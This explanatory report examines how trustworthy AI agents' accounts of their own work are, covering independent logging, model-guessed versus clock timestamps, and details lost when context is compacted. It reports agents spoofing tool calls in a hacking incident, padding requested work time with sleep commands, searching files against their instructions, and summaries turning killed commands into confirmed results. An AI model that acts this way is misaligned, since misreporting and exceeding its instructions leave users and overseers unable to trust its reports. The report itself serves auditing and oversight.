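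METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found spoofed tool calls in some transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The recorder should therefore be independent of the agent. At a minimum, it should run under an account the agent can't use and store its entries where the agent can't write. Dai and colleagues also blocked every network route except the one through their recorder, so the agent couldn't use the network without being logged.

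None of the sixteen audited agent frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Many operators could still get a second record with little extra work, because mail gateways, databases and payment systems often keep logs already.

### What EU law will require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. After a delay adopted in July 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028.

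Whether Article 12 applies to an agent depends on what the agent does. It probably covers an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that converts files for a developer. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about a system, or who should write them. A company could therefore have automatic logs and still be unable to show that a person approved every email. International and European standards bodies are each preparing a more detailed logging standard, and both standards were close to final in September 2026.

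### The cost of logging everything

Storage is rarely the main difficulty with detailed logs. Dai and colleagues calculated that on one set of runs their second log needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The log they actually kept was 2.78 times the size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers saved each rewrite. Searching the entries can be harder. Greptime (2026), a database company, says OpenTelemetry moved away from recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced too many events to query easily.

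Privacy is a more serious concern, because tool outputs can contain passwords, customer records and private messages, and a complete log copies all of them. Partly for this reason, an earlier version of OpenTelemetry's conventions advised against capturing tool outputs by default. But a log without them can't show whether the tests passed. One compromise is to remove secrets before storing the text. After repairs, NovaFabric's filter removed all 14 types of planted credential in a small test and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. Names and medical details are harder to recognise than passwords, so logs also need limits on who can read them and how long they are kept.

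A complete log is also tedious to read. Dai and colleagues found that AI readers identified the fault about as often with both logs as with the first alone, and on one set of runs a reader did slightly worse with both. Software could compare the two logs far more reliably. If a harness logged each request and result separately, the median SWE-chat session would produce 118 entries. Few developers will read that much after every session, so most will keep asking agents for summaries.

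## Timestamps from a system clock and times stated by the model

Agents' summaries often include times. In the twelve-file example, the agent reported that its work took about 40 minutes, but the log, which used the computer's clock, covered two and a half hours. The 40-minute figure came from the model, which has no clock, and a reader could not tell that from the figure alone.

### Why a model has no clock

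A language model reads and produces tokens without any measure of how long each one takes, so any time it states is a guess unless the time appears in its text. The harness may include the date in the prompt. A tool may also return the time, for example when the agent runs `date` or lists a folder with the time each file last changed.

Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model has learned from its training data how long many tasks take people, and a prompt can give it the current time, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time that has passed since it began a reply. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service or 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The code could be identical in all three cases, so the model couldn't work out the duration by reading it.

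Time spent waiting can be just as hard to see in the context window. A test suite that prints "all tests passed" leaves the same words there whether it ran for two seconds or forty minutes. A clock reading in the prompt also becomes outdated. If the harness supplies the time at 21:00 and never updates it, the model still has only "21:00" when it writes its report at 23:30.

### Estimates from older models

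Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 tasks, which ranged from writing a "hello world" program to building a text-search engine for regular expressions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

After each task, Garikaparthi showed the model the task and its response and asked how long the response had taken to generate. GPT-4o's estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3-7B's was close, at 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but Garikaparthi thinks this was probably a coincidence because the model's estimates didn't vary with the actual times from task to task.

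The errors were larger when GPT-5 and GPT-4o worked as agents on six multi-step tasks. GPT-4o gave a time of "30 seconds" for runs that lasted ten minutes. Four of its six runs ended after 609 to 616 seconds, and these appear to be the four it failed, so a time limit may have stopped them. GPT-5 completed all six tasks and usually overestimated its time. It reorganised some old code in 67 seconds, then gave an estimate 28 times as long, about half an hour, which would be believable for a human programmer.

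A model may also overlook the time it spends reasoning. Garikaparthi ran Qwen3-8B with and without a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. The mode produced three to five times as many tokens, but the model's forecasts didn't grow to match. Its typical forecast was 78% of the actual time without the mode and 59% with it.

All four models are now old, and six agent tasks are too few to establish a typical error. The study is more useful for showing how a model can produce a plausible duration without any evidence of the time.

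### What current agents can work out

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more recent agents: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The benchmark uses 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks to measure whether an agent can predict how long a task will take, work for a requested time, and estimate afterwards how long it worked.

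Each agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools. A supervisor process outside the container starts a timer when it delivers the task and stops the timer when the agent's session ends. The agent can check the time, but it can't see or change the recorded duration. Researchers can therefore compare the agent's estimate with an independent measurement.

The researchers tested estimates made afterwards on 23 tasks. Ten involved reproducing published research, ten were graduate-level science questions, and three involved using a computer's terminal. Each agent first completed the tasks without being asked to take a particular amount of time. The researchers then asked "How long did it take you to complete this task?" under five conditions and collected two answers per task in each condition.

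| Condition | What the agent could use to answer |
|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of its finished session, its usual tools and a tool that gave the elapsed time |
| Native | A copy of its finished session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | A copy of its finished session, with all tools turned off |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session log, with no tools |
| Scrubbed | A rebuilt transcript without timestamps, other explicit time cues or the model's encrypted reasoning |

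The researchers measured error as a factor, so if a run took ten minutes, estimates of five and twenty minutes are both wrong by a factor of 2. They averaged these factors using the geometric mean, which suits ratios.

The agents' estimates were almost exactly right when they had the elapsed-time tool. Their errors changed little across the next three conditions, even when they had no tools. When Sol could see the time cues, its typical error was a factor of 1.07, so its estimate for a ten-minute run would typically be off by less than a minute.

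Scrubbing the transcript raised Sol's typical error about fivefold, to a factor of 5.38, so Sol might estimate a ten-minute run at about 54 minutes or just under two. Astra's error grew 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to about 2.6, which implies errors of roughly 1.04 for Astra and 1.4 for Fable before the scrubbing. Fable could therefore be noticeably wrong even with the cues, estimating an hour's work at 43 or 84 minutes.

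Every transcript the researchers examined contained time cues. A testing tool might print "Finished in 2.34s", a folder listing might show when files changed, and a software project's history contains dates. Many agents searched their own transcripts for these cues, so a good estimate from a current agent is largely reconstructed from machine timestamps. Some transcripts also contained remarks by the model such as "this should take about ten minutes", which are forecasts and therefore poor evidence of how long anything took.

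The scrubbed condition removed the model's reasoning as well as the time cues, so the lost timestamps may not explain the whole increase. This matters most for the science questions, where runs are mostly reasoning and the scrubbed transcript may contain little beyond the question and answer. Those questions accounted for most of Sol's and Astra's error. Without them, the typical errors in the scrubbed condition were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

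An agent may be able to estimate roughly how long a longer run took from the number of steps in it. In an earlier study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared the agents' runtime estimates with a count of the events visible in each transcript. In Claude Code, the count had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual runtime, and the agents' estimates had a correlation of 0.86. In Codex, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48. A high correlation means only that longer runs tended to get longer estimates, so every estimate could still be ten times too long.

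The agents also differed in whether they would guess. In the scrubbed condition, Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 first answers and Fable gave none in 8. Sol always gave a number, and its numbers were the furthest from the truth. The researchers then asked for a best estimate, so Astra's measured error includes guesses it had not offered at first. In a task report, leaving the duration out would have been better than guessing.

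### Having the time and using it

Some agents get a correct clock reading but use it badly. In an AgentTime run, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, began counting from that reading, and answered at 15 minutes. An agent that reports its duration as the last clock reading minus the first would make the same mistake, because it would leave out the time before the first reading. The start time should therefore come from the harness.

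Timestamps may also fail to change what an agent does with old information. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote and generated conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, and timestamped every message. They varied the delay before the user's last question and asked people whether the agent should look again. For example, a share price needs checking again after a few hours, but the radius of the Earth doesn't. No model scored above 65% on agreement with the human answers, where random guessing scores 50%.

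These models are also older, and deciding whether information is out of date is harder than reading a clock. Still, an agent could make the same mistake with a test result. It might know that the tests passed at 21:10 and that it edited the code at 22:40, yet report that the current version passes.

### False times in patients' diaries

People have clocks, but they don't always write down the correct time. Doctors ask patients to keep diaries of symptoms such as pain because people recall them poorly. Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries* that the diaries don't serve this purpose if patients don't fill them in when they should.

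The team asked people with chronic pain to make three diary entries a day at set times for 21 days. Some used a paper diary in a binder that electronically recorded when they used it. Others used an electronic diary that timestamped each entry automatically. The researchers could then compare the times patients wrote on paper with the times they had used the diary.

According to the team's longer report, *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003), the paper group handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times, counting entries within 15 minutes either side. The binder's record showed that only 11% were on time. Each patient was assigned 63 entries, so about 57 were on time according to the cards and about 7 according to the binder. A wider window made little difference, though PharmaVoice, a trade magazine, gives 20% for entries within a 90-minute window in the 2002 study.

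On 32% of the study days, patients didn't open the binder, yet they later submitted cards for more than 90% of those days' assigned times. The electronic group made 94% of its entries on time. One of the institutions involved was Invivodata, a supplier of electronic diaries. The electronic diary also had features to encourage prompt entries, so comparing the two diaries doesn't isolate the effect of the timestamp. It is much harder to find another explanation for the gap between the written times and the binder's record.

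The pain score on a card may have been correct even though its time was false, as with a backdated laboratory entry. The cards looked complete and filled in on time, so the researchers needed the binder's record to discover the false times.

The same thing can happen in an agent's work notes. If a user asks for a time beside every note, the model could write "21:40 switched to the second solver" without checking a clock, because the format calls for a time. It need not be trying to hide anything, and the next note might have an equally plausible time.

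A better method is to have the computer fill in the time when it saves the note:

```
echo "$(date -u +%FT%TZ) switched to the second solver" >> notes.md
```

The part in brackets makes the computer insert the current date and time, so the model doesn't have to supply them. A reader can check the logged command to see whether the clock supplied the time or the model typed it.

### Who supplies the time

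US drug regulation already requires some timestamps to come from a computer rather than from the person doing the work. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that FDA's rules require. For systems with controlled access, section 11.10(e) requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record the date and time when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information, and the organisation must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record.

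The important word for agents is "independently", because the rule is meant to keep the operator from supplying the time. A timestamp from the harness's clock serves that purpose, but a time typed by the model doesn't, because the model is doing the operator's job. The model's time is computer-generated only in the literal sense that a computer runs the model.

Part 11 doesn't apply to most software projects, but it could apply if a drug company used an agent to create or change records that the FDA requires. Section 11.10(e) sets no figure for how accurate the clock must be, so an organisation has to decide how large an error it can accept.

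### Two kinds of clock

Computers have two kinds of clock that matter for a log. A wall clock gives the date and time of day. A monotonic clock counts steadily upwards from an arbitrary starting point, often when the computer booted.

The wall clock can jump because people and software correct it. Suppose a command starts at 22:00:00 and runs for 40 seconds, and the computer moves its wall clock back by a minute while the command is running. The logged finish time would be 21:59:40, 20 seconds before the start. A monotonic clock never goes backwards, so subtracting its start reading from its finish reading gives the correct 40 seconds.

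A monotonic clock reading doesn't give the date, and readings from two computers have no common starting point. A good log entry therefore includes a wall-clock time, while the harness calculates durations from the monotonic clock. AgentTime's supervisor uses a monotonic timer to measure durations.

On Linux, the standard monotonic clock stops while the computer is suspended. If a developer closes a laptop for eight hours in the middle of a run, this clock might show 50 minutes of work while the wall clock shows nearly nine hours. Both figures could be useful, but a report should make clear which one it gives.

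### Time zones and synchronisation

A time such as "21:50" is incomplete without a date and time zone. Containers often use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while the developer's laptop uses local time. In London in July, a file that an agent saves at 21:50 by the laptop's clock may be timestamped 20:50 in the container. An agent that combines the two times without converting them will be wrong by an hour.

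A local time can also occur twice in one night, as 01:30 does when British clocks go back in October. Using UTC in logs avoids this, as in `2026-10-25T01:30:00Z`, where the final Z means UTC. Software can later convert the time to the reader's local time. In its guidance, MHRA asks organisations that share data across sites to specify the time zone and to give staff access to synchronised clocks.

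Synchronisation is necessary because computer clocks drift. An ordinary clock may gain or lose a second or so a day, and a paused virtual machine can resume with its clock hours behind. Most computers regularly correct their clocks against a time server using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). NTP usually keeps clocks within a fraction of a second of each other, but it can fail without anyone noticing, for example when a firewall blocks it.

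### How a two-minute error reverses two events

Clock errors matter most when a reader combines logs from several machines. In this invented example, an agent edits code on one machine and a separate server tests it. The server's clock is two minutes fast.

| Event | Where it happens | Correct time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests start | Test server | 10:00:30 | 10:02:30 |
| The agent saves its last edit | Agent's machine | 10:01:30 | 10:01:30 |

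The server tests the code as it stood at 10:00:30, so the tests don't cover the last edit. But if someone merges the two logs and sorts them by time, the edit appears to come a minute before the tests. The merged log then seems to support the agent's report that the final version passes all tests, even though nobody has changed an entry and each machine wrote its entry promptly.

The two events were one minute apart, but the clocks differed by two minutes, so the timestamps reversed their order. If the edit had come five minutes after the tests started, the timestamps would have shown the right order but the wrong interval. The recorded order of two events on different machines is reliable only if the gap between them is larger than the possible difference between the clocks.

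Comparing OpenTelemetry's separate fields for event time and observation time could reveal this error. If software on the agent's machine collected the server's log entries as they arrived, it would record the entry about the tests with an observation time of 10:00:31, from its own clock, and an event time of 10:02:30. An event can't be observed before it happens, so one of the clocks must be wrong. A slow server clock would be harder to detect, because the entry would look as if it had taken two minutes to arrive.

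The two machines can also measure the difference by exchanging a message, as NTP does:

1. The agent's machine sends a message at 10:00:00.00 by its own clock.
2. The server receives it at 10:02:00.05 by its clock.
3. The server replies at 10:02:00.06.
4. The agent's machine receives the reply at 10:00:00.11.

If t1 to t4 are these four times, the difference between the clocks is:

```
((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2 = (120.05 + 119.95) / 2 = 120 seconds
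```

Averaging the two directions cancels out the travel time if the message takes equally long each way. The total travel time here is 0.10 seconds, so even very uneven travel times could put the answer off by at most 0.05 seconds. The result gives the difference between the clocks but doesn't show which one is wrong. To find that out, someone has to compare them with a reliable time source.

A reader can often establish the order of events without clocks. If the server records a fingerprint of the code it tested, a reader can compare it with a fingerprint of the final version. In this example the two would differ, which would disprove the agent's claim regardless of the timestamps. The position of entries in a single append-only log also shows the order in which the harness wrote them, even if the system clock jumped between entries.

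### What a timestamp proves

An ordinary timestamp shows what the computer's clock read when software created the log entry, assuming nobody has altered the timestamp since. An agent with administrator rights may be able to change both the clock and the log.

A trusted timestamp reduces the need to rely on that computer. RFC 3161, an internet standard published in 2001, describes how to get one. The harness calculates a fingerprint of the log and sends only the fingerprint to an outside service called a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the two together and returns the result. Anyone who has the log can later recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature.

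A trusted timestamp proves that the log existed, in exactly its signed form, by the time the authority signed it. It doesn't show how long before that the entries were written. Someone could invent a whole evening's entries at 23:00 and get a valid trusted timestamp for them at 23:01.

Regular trusted timestamps make this much harder. Suppose the harness obtains one at 22:00, writes it into a hash-chained log, and obtains another at 22:10. Entries between the two must have been created in those ten minutes. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the authority's first signature, which nobody could have predicted, and the second signature covers the entries, so they must have existed by 22:10. For most coding tasks this is more effort than the log is worth, but it could suit an agent that handles payments or trial data.

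Even then, the timestamps show only when the entries were created, not whether they are true. An entry about something that happened earlier needs a separate time for that event, which the authority can't confirm.

The date on a file is even weaker evidence, because ordinary software can set it to anything. While running AgentTime, the researchers used a program that set the date of every submitted file in one group of tasks to 1 January 1970. A common Python packaging tool rejects files dated before 1980, so 14 of 47 submissions failed to build and initially scored zero. The researchers changed the dates to 1 January 2000 and regraded the work. Neither machine-set date showed when the agents wrote the files.

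Accurate start and end times also don't show that an agent was working in between. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify from timestamped transcripts, the agent ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished the task. If one of those agents reported "I worked on this for an hour", the timestamps would match the hour, and the reader would have to check the tool calls to find the sleep command.

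## What is lost when an agent's context is truncated or summarised

By the time an agent writes its final report on a long run, much of the history may be gone from its context window. Harnesses usually free up space by dropping old messages, clearing old tool results, or having a model write a summary.

### Dropping old messages

The simplest method is to delete the oldest messages, normally keeping the user's original request, until the rest fits in the context window. The remaining messages are unchanged, so this introduces no misleading paraphrase. But the agent knows nothing about the deleted part, and it has no sign that anything is missing unless the harness leaves a marker.

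In the twelve-file example, suppose the harness deletes everything before 22:00 from the agent's context. When the agent writes its report at 23:30, it could list the output folder and find the converted files 1–7. The folder wouldn't show that the agent had checked them.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how truncating or summarising an agent's history affects its success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks in simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of the tasks with its full history, 76.8% with written summaries, and 53.2% when the harness kept only the most recent part of the history. Dropping messages made little difference on easy tasks, but on hard ones the success rate fell from 69.8% to 18.5%.

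The average number of steps also rose from 12.1 to 30.0, which suggests that the agents repeated work they had lost. Repetition makes accurate reporting harder, because an agent that checks a file, loses the result and checks it again may report one check when the log has two, possibly with different outcomes.

### Clearing old tool results

Tool outputs take up a lot of space, so some harnesses remove only those. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested one such method in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. After every turn, the harness works backwards through the history, keeping the last exchange and the most recent outputs, up to 40,000 tokens by default. It replaces older outputs with the placeholder "[Old tool result content cleared]" but keeps the name and arguments of each call. The harness does this without calling a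 model, and only if it would free at least 20,000 tokens.

OpenClaw, another open-source agent, has a similar feature. According to OpenClaw's *Session Pruning* (2026), the feature trims tool results just before each request to the model and never changes messages from the user or the model.

After tool output is cleared from its context, the agent can still see that it ran `python check.py out/1-7`, but not what the script printed. It can still see the comment it made at the time, such as "all seven pass". If that comment was wrong, the agent can no longer check it against the original output and will probably repeat it in its report.

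Anthropic describes clearing as a way to drop old results that the agent can fetch again. This works well for a file that hasn't changed, but not for the output of a test that ran before an edit, because running the test again gives a result for the new code. An agent asked whether the tests passed before its change would have to restore the old version to find out.

### Having a model write a summary

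Most coding agents rely on summaries. The default method in Salle and colleagues' experiments works like this:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history after each turn.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far. Most harnesses set the threshold at about 90–95% of the context window.
3. The harness starts a fresh context with the system instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue.
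4. When the window fills again, the model summarises the newer messages together with the first summary.

The second summary is therefore partly a summary of the first. If the first left out a failed test, the model cannot recover that result from the text in its context.

A summary often also includes a plan alongside the shortened history. Min and Chen collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. The prompt in Codex CLI, for example, asks for "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". The model has to work out the plan while it writes up the past.

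Min and Chen examined 667 summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt. They used a separate AI model to judge whether each of the 26,881 entries contained information from a tool output or the previous summary. It found no such source for 17.9%. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, such as account numbers, but 67.7% for open tasks and 86.1% for pending user requests. These figures are upper limits, because the judge tended to reject entries that did have a source.

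Entries without a source were correct about as often as those with one (90.6% against 92.2%), and some, such as plans, wouldn't be expected to appear in a tool output. But the agent can't tell which entries came from the environment and which the model inferred. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a task to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

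Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary, and 22 of those entries had no support in any earlier output. AI models did the tracing under written instructions, so the counts may not be exact.

A summary can also misstate facts the agent has already established. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that dropped a confirmed answer, "Tom Thumb", and put an invented name in its place. The agent then searched for the wrong name and never recovered the right one. Such a run produces no error message, so a user would notice only when the final answer turned out to be wrong.

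### What Claude Code keeps, and what stays on disk

According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a summary in Claude Code keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, the files involved along with important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. Full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning are no longer in the context.

After compaction, Claude Code reloads some material from disk, including the project's main instruction file and the notes the agent keeps between sessions. Anthropic explains that Claude Code also re-reads up to five of the session's most recently modified files. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path. Instructions for particular folders enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, so compaction summarises them along with everything else and they don't reload immediately.

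Reloading a file gives the agent its current contents, which are what it needs to continue editing. It doesn't show what the file contained an hour earlier or which attempts the agent abandoned, and these can matter as much as the final version in a report on what happened.

The full history usually survives outside the context window. Pearce explains in a personal blog post, *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, that Claude Code appends the summary to the session's transcript file as a new line and leaves the original messages in place. When work continues, Claude Code loads the summary instead of those messages. OpenClaw also leaves the history on disk unchanged when it trims tool results.

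The history can still be lost. Claude Code keeps transcripts for only 30 days by default, although Willison (2025) shows how to extend this in the settings. Users can also turn off transcript writing, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*. *claude code session continuation* (2026) reports that a session sometimes continues in a second file after compaction. Someone who reads only one file will then miss part of the run.

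### A killed command recorded as a success

Tamba (2026), in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, documents what happened when Claude Code summarised the output of commands that had run out of time. The failure went through four stages:

1. A long-running command printed part of its output to the terminal.
2. The command timed out and ended with exit code 143.
3. The compaction summary recorded the partial output as confirmed results.
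4. Later sessions inherited the summary and treated those results as true without checking them again.

On Unix-like systems, an exit code of 143 normally means that a program stopped because another process sent it a termination signal. The code is 128 plus 15, the signal's number. It doesn't show how much the program had saved before it stopped.

Tamba attributes the failure to confusing observed results with saved ones. A result is observed once it appears in the terminal, but it is saved only when it is in durable storage, such as a file or a database. Many programs print a line for each item and write all the results to disk at the end. If the system kills such a program after nine items, the terminal shows nine successes and the output file may be empty. Files 8 and 9 in the twelve-file example went missing this way.

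Vaughan's *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, a guide for Codex users that shares the paper's main title, gives more detail second-hand. It describes a summary that listed iterations A1 and A2 as completed successfully, although the output file contained no successful entries and eleven HTTP 400 errors. A web service returns this error when it rejects a request as invalid. By this account, a session running Claude Opus 4.6 received the false confirmation from an earlier session running Opus 4.7. The model in the later session had only the summary to rely on unless it opened the output file.

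Vaughan reports that the paper is based on four instances from a single 48-hour workflow and gives no rate. Four cases show that the failure happens, but not how often it affects killed commands. The cause doesn't seem peculiar to that workflow, though. Any agent could make the same mistake if its summary keeps the printed lines and omits the exit code.

The paper's subtitle says that the tools "fabricate" results, which is a little misleading. As Vaughan notes, the agent did see those lines in the terminal. Its mistake was to conclude that the work behind them was complete and saved. Telling the model not to invent anything would therefore probably do little good, whereas telling it to open the output file would expose the error.

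Vaughan suggests a hook that detects exit code 143 and replaces the command's output with a warning before the model reads it. This is sensible as long as the full output stays in the log. Vaughan also recommends compacting earlier, so that each summary has less material to cover. That is more doubtful, because compacting earlier means more summaries in the same run, and each one may lose information.

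### Questions that come later

When a harness compacts the history, nobody yet knows which details will matter. *KVMem* (2026), which proposes a way to keep very long agent histories available, gives a short argument for why this limits any summary. Let C be the compaction method, and let H₁ and H₂ be two histories. Because C discards information, there can be cases where:

```
C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂
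```

Suppose an agent converts and checks files 10–12 in one run, but only converts them in another. If the summary of each run reads "files 10–12 converted", the agent can't tell from its context which run took place. If a user then asks "Did you check files 10–12?", the agent can answer reliably only by consulting something other than the summary. Otherwise it should say that it doesn't know.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with MultiRC, a reading test that has several questions about each paragraph. For each of 300 paragraphs, the researchers treated one question as known and the others as hidden. An AI model, gpt-6-luna, chose the sentences needed for the known question, and the researchers cut the text to a quarter of its length. The same model then answered both kinds of question. For comparison,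 they also cut the paragraphs to the same length by deleting sentences at random.

Choosing sentences for the known question raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 percentage points over random deletion. It had no detectable benefit on the hidden questions, where the difference was −0.4 points (95% interval −1.5 to +0.6).

One paragraph was about the Russian writer Pushkin. The known question asked whether he was a published author recognised in literary circles, and the method kept the two sentences that answered it. A hidden question asked what was happening to him in 1820. The method had removed the sentence about his transfer from the capital, and the model's probability for the correct answer fell from 0.99 to 0.00.

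Scores on hidden questions rose by 4.3 points when those questions drew on some of the same sentences as the known one, but were 2.9 points lower than under random deletion when they drew on different sentences.

Two AI models also wrote summaries. Those written for the known question led to correct answers on it about 89% of the time, but on the hidden questions, one model's summaries did worse than random deletion and the other's showed no detectable gain over it. When the models wrote for unknown later questions instead, their summaries beat random deletion on the hidden questions by 7.6 and 10.9 points.

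The result was different for 390 partial recordings of customer-service agents from a benchmark called τ-bench. The known question was which identifier, such as an order number, the agent would use in its next tool call. The hidden questions were the same but about later calls. Selecting text for the next call improved accuracy on the later ones by 22.3 points over random deletion, probably because an agent handling one customer's case keeps returning to the same orders and products.

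A user's questions after a run seem closer to the hidden MultiRC questions than to the later tool calls, though this is an inference, because Yao and colleagues didn't ask agents to account for their own work. A coding agent's summary mainly serves the next step of the task, but users tend to ask about steps that are already over, such as whether the agent ran the tests before the edit, why it abandoned the first solver, or which files it skipped. The agent may need none of that information to continue, so a summary written for that purpose may leave it out. The final report answers much the same questions, even if the user never asks them.

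Names and numbers that an agent uses throughout a task are more likely to survive truncation or summarisation than a record of whether it completed a particular step. If an agent worked with order 4471 all evening, the order number will probably survive because every step needed it. A record of whether the agent confirmed the refund on that order is easier to lose.

Letting a model retrieve deleted context doesn't fully make up for deleting it. When Yao and colleagues let a model fetch deleted parts of the τ-bench recordings on demand, it reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 88.8% when it had the whole recording. It also read slightly more text in total than the whole recording contained.

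### What repeated summaries do

A long run may go through compaction many times. The simplest estimate of the damage assumes that a detail has the same probability p of surviving each compaction, whatever happened at the earlier ones. Its probability of surviving k compactions is then p^k:

| Chance of surviving one compaction | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
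| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

Even a summariser that keeps nine details in ten would lose about two-thirds of them in ten rounds.

In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) tested repeated compaction. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited 64 source files in a single long session. At the start, it read ten invented facts, including a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, from a file that the test then deleted. The session went through 108 compactions, and Saha searched each summary for the facts.

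Of the 108 summaries, 106, including the first, contained none of the ten facts. The other two contained all ten, after one of the agent's searches happened to bring the facts back into its context. The facts were missing again from the next summary.

In a second session, the harness put the facts back into the context after every compaction. This time 53 of the 138 summaries contained all ten facts and 85 contained none. No summary in either session contained only some of them.

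This pattern doesn't fit the simple formula p^k, which assumes that each fact in a group survives or disappears independently of the others. In the second session, each fact appeared in 38% of the summaries. If the ten facts had been independent, about 99% of the summaries would have contained some but not all of them. Saha's explanation is that the summariser kept or dropped the facts as a block. They had arrived together in one list, so details scattered across a real run might not behave like this.

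The probability also changed over time. The first three summaries of the second session contained none of the ten facts, 53 of the next 63 contained all ten, and the last 72 contained none. Saha doesn't fully explain the change.

Salle and colleagues' results depart from the formula in the other direction. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from scratch, they tracked three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, so about 69% survived. At that rate, less than 3% would have remained by the tenth summary, but about 36% did. This may be partly because the average combines very different models: Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The formula is still a useful warning that losses build up, but it can't predict how much of a particular run will remain.

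Saha's test had only one session of each kind and used a small model, so a larger model might keep more. The final report is a poor measure of what the summaries kept. In the first session it contained all ten facts, but the agent had found them by searching its own session files on disk with shell commands, which its instructions prohibited.

In the second session, the agent lost track of the audit's 16 phases and invented a numbering that reached "Phase 52: Files 203–206". It skipped two real phases and audited some finished files again. Each summary repeated the invented numbering, and in a report it would have looked like a precise account of progress.

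### Enough to continue, too little to report

Compaction often does little harm to task performance. Salle and colleagues ran agents on ProgramBench and two other benchmarks of long tasks, and varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. In a separate, smaller experiment by Saha, all 12 coding runs went through at least one compaction and passed their tests.

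There were exceptions on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when a smaller model wrote its summaries. Still, no other method the researchers tried reliably beat the ordinary summary, including one that saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it.

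Salle and colleagues argue that benchmarks like these are unusually forgiving because the goal stays fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's progress is in its files. After compaction, the agent can open the files and see what remains to be done.

A report needs information that the files often don't contain. In the twelve-file example, the output folder would show that the converted versions of files 8 and 9 are missing. It wouldn't show that nobody checked files 10–12, because an unchecked file looks the same as a checked one. An agent that no longer knew which tests it had run could still get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the finished files. An agent can make false claims with its whole history in view, but after compaction even an agent that tries to be accurate may lack the information it needs.

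Summaries lose instructions about how to work more often than requirements for what to build. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, compared with 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent should leave alone.

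Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. Salle and colleagues put the survival rate in that study at about 17% for constraints such as a ban on deleting emails without confirmation. The study mostly used open-weight models with smaller context windows, and simulated compaction by cutting recordings off at 100,000 tokens. The 81% from real sessions is probably a better guide to ordinary coding work, though the figure was 75.5% with a second AI judge.

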